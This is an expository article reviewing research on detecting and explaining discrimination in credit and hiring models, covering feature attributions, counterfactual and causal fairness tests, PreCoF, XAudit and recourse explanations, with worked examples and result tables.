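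The subtraction shows where a gap arises in the model but, like a single score, it can't show whether using the input is justified. To judge that, the auditor needs repayment data and must find out whether another model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

Some gap is hard to avoid when repayment rates differ between groups. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues examined US credit records in which 22% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 13% of others. They point out that a model that predicts those rates accurately needs inputs that differ between the groups on average.

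But past discrimination may have contributed to the default rates. Blattner, Stark and colleagues describe advocacy groups' argument that lenders charged minority borrowers more for credit, and that the higher payments made them more likely to default. A model trained on those defaults would rate these borrowers as riskier than they would have been at a fair price. An input could then predict default within each group and still reflect past discrimination, so its predictive power is good evidence of a business need but weaker evidence that discrimination didn't cause the gap.

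### Do the tools find the right inputs?

Blattner, Stark and colleagues carried out their study for FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, with researchers at Stanford University. They gave the same credit models to seven companies that sell explanation tools, and also tried open-source methods. One of the companies was SolasAI, which is now suing to challenge the CFPB's revised rule.

The researchers trained four models on credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The two fairly simple models were a logistic regression, which works much like a points system, and a small neural network. The other two, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model that adds up many small decision trees, used hundreds of inputs. The data did not record race, so the researchers estimated it and combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one group. With the pass mark set for a predicted default rate of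 5% among approved applicants, the models' approval-rate ratios ranged from 0.66 to 0.81.

Six of the companies named the ten inputs that they thought contributed most to each model's gap. Two approaches subtracted one group's average SHAP scores from the other's. Others combined an input's importance in the credit model with how well it predicted minority status. Three approaches didn't use importance scores. Two of these altered the data one input at a time and measured the gap again, and the third looked for inputs that predict minority status.

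Nobody knows the true causes of a gap in real data, so the researchers compared the flagged inputs with inputs chosen at random. In their first test, they reweighted the data until a flagged input had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the gap again. For XGBoost, equalising one flagged input raised the approval-rate ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random input. Across the four models, approaches that used SHAP beat the random choice 98% of the time. Approaches that used LIME or permutation importance (the accuracy a model loses when an input's values are shuffled) beat it 88% of the time, and approaches without importance scores beat it 19% of the time.

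This is good evidence that an auditor should consider what the model relies on as well as what correlates with race, but weaker evidence that the flagged inputs are the right ones. If the researchers equalise the number of bankruptcies, they also partly equalise missed payments, debts and other things correlated with bankruptcy. A tool could therefore pass this test by flagging an input that the model doesn't use but that is closely correlated with one it does.

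A second test avoided this problem by changing only the ten flagged inputs, in the direction expected to help minority applicants. In the logistic regression, which has few inputs, the gap in average predictions fell from 0.57 to 0.05 standard deviations of the predictions. It fell only from 0.57 to 0.51 in XGBoost and from 0.56 to 0.48 in the large neural network. The approval-rate ratio for XGBoost improved in just 4% of cases. When a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, ten of them may indicate which part of the credit file produces the gap, but they account for little of it by themselves.

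The tools also disagreed with one another. For the two complex models, a pair of SHAP-based approaches shared, on average, only about two of their ten inputs. The most accurate approaches agreed on nearly six, or nearly seven when the researchers counted closely related inputs as the same. This agreement is reassuring if an auditor knows which tools are accurate, but finding out requires tests like these. An auditor of a large model should probably report groups of related inputs, such as mortgage arrears or card balances, because different tools can select different inputs from the same group.

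### Removing the flagged inputs

An obvious next step is to remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap and retrain the model. Lenders have long done this with simple models, but it worked badly in the FinRegLab study. When companies recommended inputs to drop from an XGBoost model, dropping them at best narrowed the gap but made the model much less accurate, and at worst reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap.

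The likely reason is that the other inputs contain much of the same information. If a lender removes Z but keeps a near copy of it, the retrained model can rely on the copy.

Automated searches did much better. One trained the model to predict default while keeping the gap small. Another added adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to detect group membership and the credit model to prevent that detection. A third tested many combinations of inputs and settings without using data on race, leaving someone else to compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

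Before the searches, the XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others at a fairly generous pass mark. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, while approvals of other applicants rose by 2, 0 and 8 points. But the false approval rate for minority applicants, which measures approvals that end in default, also rose, by 7, 8 and 16 points. Whether those models still meet the lender's business need is partly a judgement about how many bad loans are acceptable.

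None of the searches required a list of the inputs behind the gap, so explaining a disparity and reducing it are largely separate tasks in complex models. An explanation can still reveal an input that a lender could not defend in court or in public, and that a search for a smaller overall gap might leave in place.

Removing the protected attribute itself can cause a similar problem. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call it induced discrimination: a correction changes the influence of an unprotected input that is associated with the protected attribute. They give the example of loan clerks who set interest rates by this formula:

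rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

Here β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z stands for race and is higher for white applicants. The clerks discriminate directly but ignore postcode, x₂. Suppose that postcode has a correlation r with race, salary is unrelated to either, and the inputs are measured on a standard scale. A lender that trains a model on the clerks' decisions without race will get:

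rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

If r is 0.6, the model gives postcode a weight of 0.6, although the clerks gave it none. The lender has replaced direct discrimination with redlining, the practice of denying credit or charging more for it in minority neighbourhoods.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose including race when training the model and then, for each applicant, averaging the model's predictions over the racial mix of the population. Race becomes a constant in the formula, and postcode keeps its weight of zero. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they used SHAP and a related measure to examine established methods for making models fairer, and found that these methods can induce discrimination through associated inputs or reverse it so that the other group is disadvantaged. Their own method prevented direct discrimination and reduced group disparities while keeping accuracy relatively high.

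An auditor can look for induced discrimination by comparing feature attributions before and after a correction. If postcode matters much more afterwards, the correction may have led the model to use postcode as a substitute for race. The comparison should use independent draws, because removing race from the inputs can by itself change correlation-based scores for postcode.

The remedy has two limits. It preserves the influence of every other input, so if the clerks had already used postcode to disadvantage Black applicants, averaging over race would leave that disadvantage in place. Grabowicz and colleagues correct the affected input first, which requires judging which inputs discrimination has affected. The remedy also requires training data that records race, which US lenders often lack and some are afraid to use.

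### Regulating a model through a short summary

A regulator may be unable to inspect or retrain a lender's model, but it could still set conditions based on an explanation of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes what such conditions can achieve when the regulator sees only a short summary of a complex model.

In their theory, the lender wants accurate predictions and nothing else. It chooses a model f to minimise the average squared error, E[(y − f(x))²], where y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The regulator also wants accuracy but dislikes a gap between groups, so it tries to minimise:

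E[(y − f(x))²] + λ (E[f | majority] − E[f | minority])

The number λ is how strongly the regulator dislikes the gap. To summarise the lender's model, the regulator fits a linear formula to its predictions using only a few inputs. It can require the coefficients of that formula to take particular values, but it can't control anything that the formula misses. The lender's best response is:

f(x) = x_S·β + r(x)

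The regulator controls the first term, where x_S is the chosen inputs and β is the required coefficients. The second term is what remains of the lender's preferred model after its linear dependence on those inputs is removed. The lender meets the regulator's conditions but is otherwise unconstrained.

The choice of inputs therefore matters a great deal. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess give the example of a company that lets a manager score job applicants by whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CVs. A summary based on degrees might describe the scores better overall, but if CV gaps are associated with sex, the manager can comply with every condition about degrees and still produce a large disparity between men and women. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess proved that, for a regulator with these aims, the best inputs to include are the ones that best predict group membership.

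They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model had 518 inputs and the regulator's summary had five. A general explainer used the five inputs that best accounted for repayment, mostly signs of past trouble such as late payments. A targeted explainer used the five that best predicted minority status, including a person's average card limit and whether they usually paid off their balance. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

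| Lender's model | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no conditions | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Linear model with five inputs | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | Close to 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both explainers produced a smaller gap and better predictions than the simple linear model. This is a strong argument against requiring lenders to use only models that a person can read. According to the theory, a ban on complex models is better for the regulator only when the difference between what the regulator and the lender want is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

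The targeted explainer's advantage looks smaller in the predictions than in the approvals. Using this explainer almost closed the approval gap, but average predicted repayment still differed between the groups by 4 points, compared with 4.6 under the general explainer. A lender that used the same predictions to set interest rates or credit limits could still treat the groups quite differently, and a different pass mark might reopen the approval gap. The sample contained only people who had obtained a card, so the original gap of 4.5 points may be smaller than it would be among all applicants.

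The theory assumes that the lender does not want to discriminate. A lender that wanted to could move the discrimination into the part of the model that the summary misses, using inputs that still carry information about race after accounting for the chosen five. The regulator also has to know the data well enough to calculate the right coefficients. In the experiment, the coefficients came from a complex model that the researchers had trained for the regulator on the same data as the lender's model. The regulator in the theory also dislikes the whole gap, including any part that reflects real differences in repayment, which goes further than disparate-impact law ever did.

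### Equal outcomes for different reasons

A model can have no average gap between groups because the effects of different inputs cancel out. Suppose length of employment lowers women's average score by six points relative to men's, and women's fewer missed payments raise it by six. The average scores are equal, but a woman with a short job history and several missed payments does not benefit from other women paying on time.

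*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for such cases, the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor computes Shapley scores for many decisions, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from the scores alone. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. In the example, the second model could identify many women by their low scores for employment and high scores for missed payments.

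The test is stricter than comparing approval rates. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions must too, so a model that passes will have equal approval rates at any pass mark.

This strictness makes the test much less useful as evidence of discrimination. A lender might score everyone only on income, giving one point for each $1,000. If men earn more than women on average, their income scores will be higher on average, and the second model will predict sex better than chance. Yet the lender has applied one rule to everyone, and income may predict repayment well for both sexes. Almost any credit model would fail the test for this reason. Failing is better read as a sign that the model uses information related to the group, and it does not show whether that use is justified.

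Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, try to get closer to that question by comparing people with similar finances. They match each person with the most similar member of the other group who had the same actual outcome, such as repaying a loan. They then calculate feature attributions for both people using integrated gradients, which adds up how the prediction responds as the inputs move from a baseline, the same for both people, to each person's own values. They score the difference between the two attributions from 0, when they have the same proportions, to 1, when they are exact opposites.

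On the 1,000-record German credit dataset, an ordinary neural network scored 0.56 and gave 68% of people the same result as their match but for noticeably different reasons. Three established methods for correcting disparities raised that share to about 90%. Popoola and Sheppard's model, trained with a penalty for differences between matched explanations, reduced the score to 0.21 and the share to 17%. On US mortgage data from 2024, the other methods scored between about 0.36 and 0.40, and theirs scored 0.26.

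Popoola and Sheppard regard different reasons for the same result as disparate treatment under US credit law. That claim is too strong, because one formula can approve one applicant mainly for a high income and another mainly for a long job history. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because matched people still differ somewhat in their finances and may differ a lot in inputs that the matching leaves out. Even a model that ignores sex would therefore score above zero. A useful check would be to match people within the same sex as well, and count only the extra difference between the sexes.

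The 90% figure deserves particular caution because the three methods behind it predicted poorly on the German data. Given one good and one bad credit risk, they ranked the pair correctly between 51% and 62% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The reasons behind such weak predictions may not mean much for anyone. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that equalising outcomes does not guarantee that a model weighs similar people's finances in similar ways.

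### When explanations fit one group better

All these comparisons assume that the explanations are about equally accurate for both groups, but they may not be. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that explanations may be less informative for minority groups.

Explanations that are more accurate for one group than another can create an apparent difference between the groups or hide a real one. Suppose living in a certain district lowers an applicant's score by ten points, and equal shares of Black and white applicants live there. If the explanations capture the full ten points for white residents but only five for Black residents, the subtraction will make postcode appear to hurt white applicants more, although it contributes nothing to the gap. If a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants lives in the district, the same error will make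 postcode's contribution to the gap look too small.

LIME can have this problem because its simple formula may fit the model well around typical applicants and badly around unusual ones. An auditor can at least measure the fit for each group by comparing the formula's predictions with the model's. A similar check on the total of the SHAP scores would not reveal errors, because the scores always add up to the right total, even if the software has divided it wrongly between the inputs. The risk of such errors is greater with correlation-based scores, which are less reliable for small groups.

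Small groups also produce unstable averages. Ferrara warns that auditors who divide people by race, sex and age together may mistake noise for discrimination, and recommends testing whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The same caution applies to each input's share of a gap. But a significance test deals only with chance, so if the explanations are consistently worse for one group, a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain. An auditor with access to the model can check a suspicious share directly by changing the input for a sample of people in each group and comparing how far the predictions move.

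## Counterfactual explanations as a test for discrimination

Counterfactual explanations also come from changing an input and observing how the prediction changes, but software chooses the change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them to help people understand, contest or reverse a decision. An explanation such as "you would have got the loan if you had been white" is about as direct as evidence of discrimination gets, but an explanation that doesn't mention race is much harder to interpret.

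### Searching for the nearest applicant with a different result

When engineers train a model, they hold the data fixed and adjust the model until it fits. Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and adjust a copy of the applicant until the prediction reaches a chosen target:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the adjusted copy, f is the model, y′ is the target prediction and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the applicant. The software starts from random values of x′, finds the best compromise between the two penalties, then raises λ and repeats the search until the prediction is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the software also runs it from other starting points and keeps the best result. If race is among the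 inputs and the auditor lets it vary, the software treats it like any other input and changes it whenever that moves the prediction towards the target with the smallest penalty.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They chose a dataset on which models tend to learn a bias against black students. For five students, they asked what would have produced an average prediction (0 on the model's scale).

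| Student | Predicted grade | LSAT score | Change that gives an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 39.0 | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 48.0 | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3, black | −0.77 | 28.0 | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| 4, black | −0.83 | 28.5 | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 18.3 | LSAT of 34.9 |

The counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white. The table also allows a rough estimate of how much race affected the predictions. The white students' results imply that one LSAT point raises the prediction by about 0.034. If student 3 had been white and otherwise the same, the prediction would therefore have been about −0.19 instead of −0.77. That difference of 0.58 is equivalent to about 17 LSAT points, and student 4's results give the same figure.

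### What it means when race changes, and when it doesn't

If the nearest counterfactual changes race, the model depends on race. Every change adds to the distance, so if the change of race didn't affect the prediction, undoing it would give a nearer counterfactual. Real searches are approximate and may not find the nearest counterfactual, so an auditor should check by undoing the change and querying the model again.

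Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Student 5 is white and has a low prediction. Changing the student's race to black would lower the prediction further, so a search for a better result will never suggest it. The explanation mentions only the LSAT, even though the model lowers black students' predictions by 0.58. A disadvantaged applicant can also get an explanation that omits race, if a smaller change to another variable would produce the better result.

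Even a counterfactual that changes race does not establish that race alone decided the individual's outcome. The model penalised student 3 for race, but student 3 also needed a higher LSAT score. If a law school had admitted everyone with at least an average prediction, it would still have rejected a white applicant with the same record.

Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. That seems right for a single explanation, but auditors can also collect many explanations.

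### The distance decides which explanation appears

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of income and subtracts ten points if they are women. A woman misses the pass mark by eight points. She would have passed if she had earned $8,000 more or if she had been a man. Counterfactual explanation software reports whichever change it measures as smaller, but nothing in the model determines how many dollars of income are equivalent to a change of sex.

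As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the input varies a lot between people. Suppose the auditor counts a change of sex as a distance of 1. If applicants' incomes typically deviate from the median by $16,000, the extra $8,000 counts as 0.5, and the explanation is only about income. If incomes typically deviate by $6,000, and the model and the penalty stay the same, the extra $8,000 counts as 1.33, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan as a man.

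The auditor has to set the penalty for changing race or sex by hand more often than one might expect from the formula. When more than half of the people in a dataset share one value of a yes-or-no input, that input's median absolute deviation is zero. In data on mostly white applicants, the formula would therefore divide by zero and give a change of race an infinite penalty.

In their first attempt, Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance, which ignores the scale of each input. Grade averages span only a few points, so even large changes to them added little distance, and one student's counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4. The search also gave race fractional and negative values, such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the only real values were 0 for white and 1 for black. The researchers then forced race to be 0 or 1. For student 2, the unrestricted search had raised race to 0.9 and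 changed almost nothing else, so changing race to 1 should have been the nearest option. The published counterfactual instead keeps the student white and lowers the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is much further away by the same measure. The search almost certainly missed the nearest counterfactual, and with it the evidence that race affected student 2.

### Three tests that share a name

Auditors use "counterfactual" for three tests, which can give conflicting results for the same model. The flip test changes the protected attribute and holds every other input fixed. The nearest-counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to any of the inputs that alters the result. The causal test changes the protected attribute and everything it influences.

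The causal test comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which illustrates it with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let U be a driver's aggression, which the insurer cannot see, and let A be 1 for people of that race and 0 for others. A driver's preference for red cars is X = U + A. The insurer could predict accidents from X or from X − A.

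Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3. The causal test has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden facts from the visible ones. Here U must be 2.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A. X falls to 2.

The model that uses X now predicts 2 instead of 3, so it fails, while the model that uses X − A predicts 2 both times and passes. The flip test reverses both results, because changing A alone doesn't affect the first model's prediction but changes the second's by one. A nearest-counterfactual search on the first model might return a less red car as the change the driver should make, without showing that the car is related to race.

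In general, Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every possible result y and every value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "set A to this value and recalculate what follows from it". Probabilities are needed because the observed facts usually narrow down U without determining its exact value.

The example shows that leaving race out of a model can introduce unfairness. But an insurer that followed the causal test would be using race directly and could face a claim of disparate treatment. The flip test is closer to the usual legal question. US courts often ask whether an employer treated someone worse than a "similarly situated" person without the protected attribute, and *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* quotes a federal appeals court asking in 2019 how similar the two must be.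 Flipping one input lets the auditor compare applications that are identical in every other respect.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Proxies it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Query access, with the attribute among the inputs | None, unless the auditor names a proxy and changes it too |
| Nearest counterfactual | Query access and a measure of distance | Any input that cheaply changes the result, but without showing that it is a proxy |
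| Causal test | A causal model of the applicants' lives | Inputs that the attribute influences, if the causal model is right |

The causal test misses proxies that are correlated with race but not caused by it. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model passes if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. A mother's race influences her child's race but not the reverse, so a model that used the mother's race would pass unless the auditor also listed that as protected. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, add that some of the causal assumptions are untestable, and that the law in several countries doesn't require a causal link to the protected attribute. The causal test can also be too strict. If employers' prejudice lowers a group's incomes, a lender that relies on income fails, even if income predicts repayment well. Kusner and colleagues mention variants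 that permit some causal routes, but someone has to decide which ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the causal test adds much to comparing approval rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every model that passes the test has equal rates across groups, and that a trivial modification makes any model with equal rates pass. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The first half of Rosenblatt's claim fails if something else causes both race and an input, because a model that uses the input can then pass the test with unequal rates. The second half concerns a modified model, not the one an auditor has to judge. A lender that carefully ranked white applicants and approved the same share of Black applicants by lottery would have equal approval rates, but many people would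 have received a different decision had they belonged to the other group.

### Counting counterfactuals across groups

Goethals and colleagues use counterfactual explanations to test for bias across whole groups, a method they call PreCoF. To detect explicit bias, meaning direct use of the protected attribute, they flip that attribute for everyone who got an unfavourable prediction and count how many predictions change. In a model trained on the Adult income data, flipping sex gave 13 women a favourable prediction but only one man. Auditors can also flip combinations of attributes, for example to detect a model that penalises only Black women.

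For implicit bias, which works through other inputs, they remove the protected attribute and retrain the model. They then change one remaining input at a time for each refused person, trying a set of typical values, and record whether the result changes. For input j:

PreCoF(j) = share of the refused protected group whom changing j alone would rescue − the same share for everyone else

The paper's toy example has five boys and five girls, and a rule that fails every pupil who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The rule fails four girls and three boys. Changing school would let all four girls pass but only one of the three boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A higher IQ would let one boy and no girls pass, so IQ scores −1/3. Hobby is the input most closely correlated with sex, but it scores zero because the rule ignores it. The score therefore improves on looking for proxies by correlation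 alone, which would single out hobby.

The table below gives results from four real datasets. The gaps are differences between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Prediction and protected attribute | Input with the highest PreCoF | Gap with the attribute in the model | Gap without the attribute | Gap without the attribute or that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
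| No reoffending, by foreign status | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Good school grades, by sex | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

National group is the clearest proxy, since it nearly restates whether someone is foreign. Removing it almost closed the gap and lowered the model's accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. Removing marital status did very little, probably because the model could still use relationship status, which has "husband" as one of its values. In the school data, the model favoured girls directly, since three boys would have had a better prediction as girls and no girl would have had one as a boy. But it also relied on which school pupils attended, and more girls went to the school with lower grades. Although girls had better grades on average, the model predicted success for fewer of them,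 and removing sex widened the gap.

Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether an input that PreCoF identifies is justified. The method's most serious weakness is that it tries only one change at a time. If a model scores a group far below the pass mark, no single change will get its members over it, and their explanations will be empty. This is why almost every input in the bar exam data appeared more often in white people's explanations. So the test could be least sensitive for the group that the model treats worst. Small groups are also a problem. Goethals and colleagues left out the German credit data because it contained too few refused people to compare.

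The method deliberately allows unrealistic changes. If all the men in a dataset are tall and all the women are short, a search limited to realistic applicants could never show that a woman would have been hired if she were taller, and an auditor needs to know this.

### Attribution size and changed decisions

An applicant's sex can strongly affect a model's score without changing the decision. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that feature attributions explain a score, while counterfactuals explain a decision. In its hiring example, adding the programming language Python to a CV would have got the applicant an interview, although SHAP ranked several other missing skills as more important.

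*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that splits a hiring system's inputs into qualifications, which the system may use, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The audit resets the protected attributes and proxies to the values of an advantaged group and scores the candidate again. The difference between the two scores is the bias in that decision. If the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark, the audit flags the decision.

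Barach tested this on the Adult data, treating a high predicted income as a successful application and sex, race and being over 40 as the protected inputs. The alternative measure was the share of each decision's total attribution that came from those inputs. Barach compared how well each measure picked out the flagged decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The size of the change in score reached 0.963, and the attribution share reached 0.265, worse than guessing. The attribution share does badly because it doesn't reflect how close a candidate is to the pass mark. Sex might account for most of the attribution for a candidate far below the pass mark without affecting the outcome, while a small effect can make a candidate near it fail.

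The 0.265 is a useful warning to anyone who ranks decisions by attribution. The 0.963 means much less, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the same intervention reverses. An auditor who has scored a candidate both ways already knows whether the decision changed and doesn't need to predict it. For the same reason, it isn't impressive that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes finds 55% of the candidates who lost out because of their protected attributes. Those candidates made up 0.9% of decisions, and an auditor can find all of them using the audit's own flags.

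The intervention also hurt some people, which is odd because it gave them advantaged traits. It reversed 8% of decisions, so about 7% went from success to rejection, and men's scores fell by 7.5 points on average. Either the audit reset the inputs to values other than those Barach describes, or one of the supposed disadvantages, most likely being over 40, helps people in this model.

Correcting every flagged decision raised women's success rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below four fifths. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected attributes and that the audit leaves unchanged.

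### How many queries an auditor needs

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or send it through the company, so it matters how much an explanation adds to each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this mathematically. In its setting, an auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, such as sex, and the company truthfully answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

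Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and wait for a pair with different decisions. If this happens in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing one. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a pass mark, one counterfactual is enough. The formula is:

x′ − x = −[(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w

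Here w is the list of weights and b sets the pass mark. The shortest straight-line route to the boundary between approval and refusal is at a right angle to the boundary, in the direction of w. The counterfactual changes every input in proportion to its weight, so an input stays the same only if its weight is zero.

This is compatible with the warning that a counterfactual which leaves race alone proves nothing, because Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance, which spreads the change over every input that matters. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance that concentrates the change in one or two inputs, since people can understand "raise your LSAT score" more easily than a slight adjustment to everything. But this hides inputs that matter but would need a larger change to alter the result. The one-query method also needs fractional values of race, which Wachter and colleagues removed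 as meaningless. Before they did so, the counterfactuals changed the race of all three white students, which would have shown an auditor that the model used race.

Other explanations help less than counterfactuals. An anchor explanation gives a range of values for each input within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, a truthful company can choose anchors that cover only applications whose results the auditor could already have worked out, so the number of queries grows with the number of inputs, much as it would without explanations. Typical anchors were more useful in experiments, cutting queries by more than half on the Adult data. For decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, the company can explain a decision by listing the questions that led to it. With a fairly small tree trained on the same data, an auditor needed 11 queries on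 average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 248 for random pairs.

The one-query result applies to simple points systems and logistic regressions, which many lenders still use, but not to neural networks or large collections of decision trees. It matters most to an auditor who sees only approvals and refusals. If the company reveals scores, the auditor can test a linear model by changing only the applicant's sex on one application and comparing the two scores.

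### Does "had your race been different" mean anything?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether such statements make sense at all. In their example, a lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina. To judge whether she would have got it if she were not Latina, we have to specify what that different Nora would be like. If being Latina consists partly of her family history, language, neighbourhood and how other people treat her, there may be no Nora who lacks all of these and is otherwise the same person. They conclude that social categories often cannot be varied in the way these tests require.

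Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that "similar" is vague. A counterfactual is true if the result changes in the situations most similar to the real one, but people can rank situations by similarity in many ways, and different rankings can give contradictory answers. The woman who missed the pass mark by eight points is a small example. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers who use counterfactuals to state the choices and value judgements behind them, but they don't reject the method entirely.

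The first objection is weak against the flip test, because the test changes an entry in a computer program, not a person's race. Wachter and colleagues defend their own method similarly, saying that its counterfactuals describe what a model "believes", which need not be true of the world. For example, a model could rate people as more trustworthy because they are Capricorns. The objection is much stronger against the causal test, which requires working out what Nora's income and address would have been if she had not been Latina. The objection about similarity applies to any search for the nearest counterfactual, because the result depends on how distance is measured.

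In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) respond with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the person's race and all causal relationships the same and identify earlier circumstances that would have led to a different result. (Loftus also helped to devise the causal test.) The auditor specifies which circumstances could have been different and how likely each alternative is, then uses a causal model to work out which alternatives would have changed the result.

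In a hiring example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer makes offers to all majority applicants but only to minority applicants whose qualifications meet a threshold. Suppose both groups have the same distribution of qualifications, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The majority applicants who get offers then have average qualifications of 0, while the minority applicants who get them average about 0.8. Bynum and colleagues treat such differences as unequal opportunity, and the comparison doesn't require imagining an applicant as a different race.

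This answers the objection about changing race, but not the one about similarity, because the auditor still has to decide which alternative circumstances count and how much. It also still needs a causal model, and it can find unequal opportunity even when an employer applies the same rule to everybody. If the employer required qualifications above 0 from all applicants, but the minority group had lower qualifications on average because of worse schools, the successful applicants in the two groups would still differ. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge the underlying question of whether the qualifications measure only what is relevant to the job or also people's access to resources.

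## How recourse explanations leave out factors that cannot be changed

A search for counterfactuals can reveal that a model uses race only if the person running the search allows race to vary. Recourse explanations hold race fixed, so race does not appear in them, however much it affected the decision.

### The cheapest change a person can make

The standard formulation comes from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define recourse as a person's ability to reverse a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. If the model f refuses an applicant x, the software looks for the list of changes a that solves this problem:

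minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this applicant. The cost function is zero when nothing changes and never decreases as a change gets bigger. For an immutable feature, the only change in A(x) is zero. Other features can change only in certain ways. For example, an applicant who has a PhD cannot lose it, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number.

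Ustun and colleagues developed the method for linear models, for which the condition for approval becomes:

Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ pass mark − current score

The sum includes only the changeable features, and wⱼ is the weight of feature j. Immutable features count only on the right-hand side, as part of the current score. If a model takes points off for race, the applicant has a larger shortfall, but the explanation lists only the changes that would make it up.

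The software can produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, by repeating the search and each time excluding the combinations of features it has already found. A longer list does not help an auditor here, because no item on it can include an immutable feature.

### Advice about the wrong factor

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 5 on this formula:

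score = 0.5 × income (in $10,000s) + 2B

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and a variable B, which is 1 for members of a favoured group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with B = 0 and an income of $80,000 scores 4, and the lender refuses the loan. Because the applicant cannot change B, the recourse explanation includes only a $20,000 increase in income. With B = 1, the same applicant would have scored 6 and passed, since members of the favoured group need an income of only $60,000.

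If the average applicant earns $70,000 and 70% of applicants belong to the favoured group, the two kinds of explanation compare as follows.

| Input | This applicant | Average | Feature attribution | Recourse explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $80,000 | $70,000 | +0.5 | Earn $20,000 more |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | −1.4 | Not mentioned |

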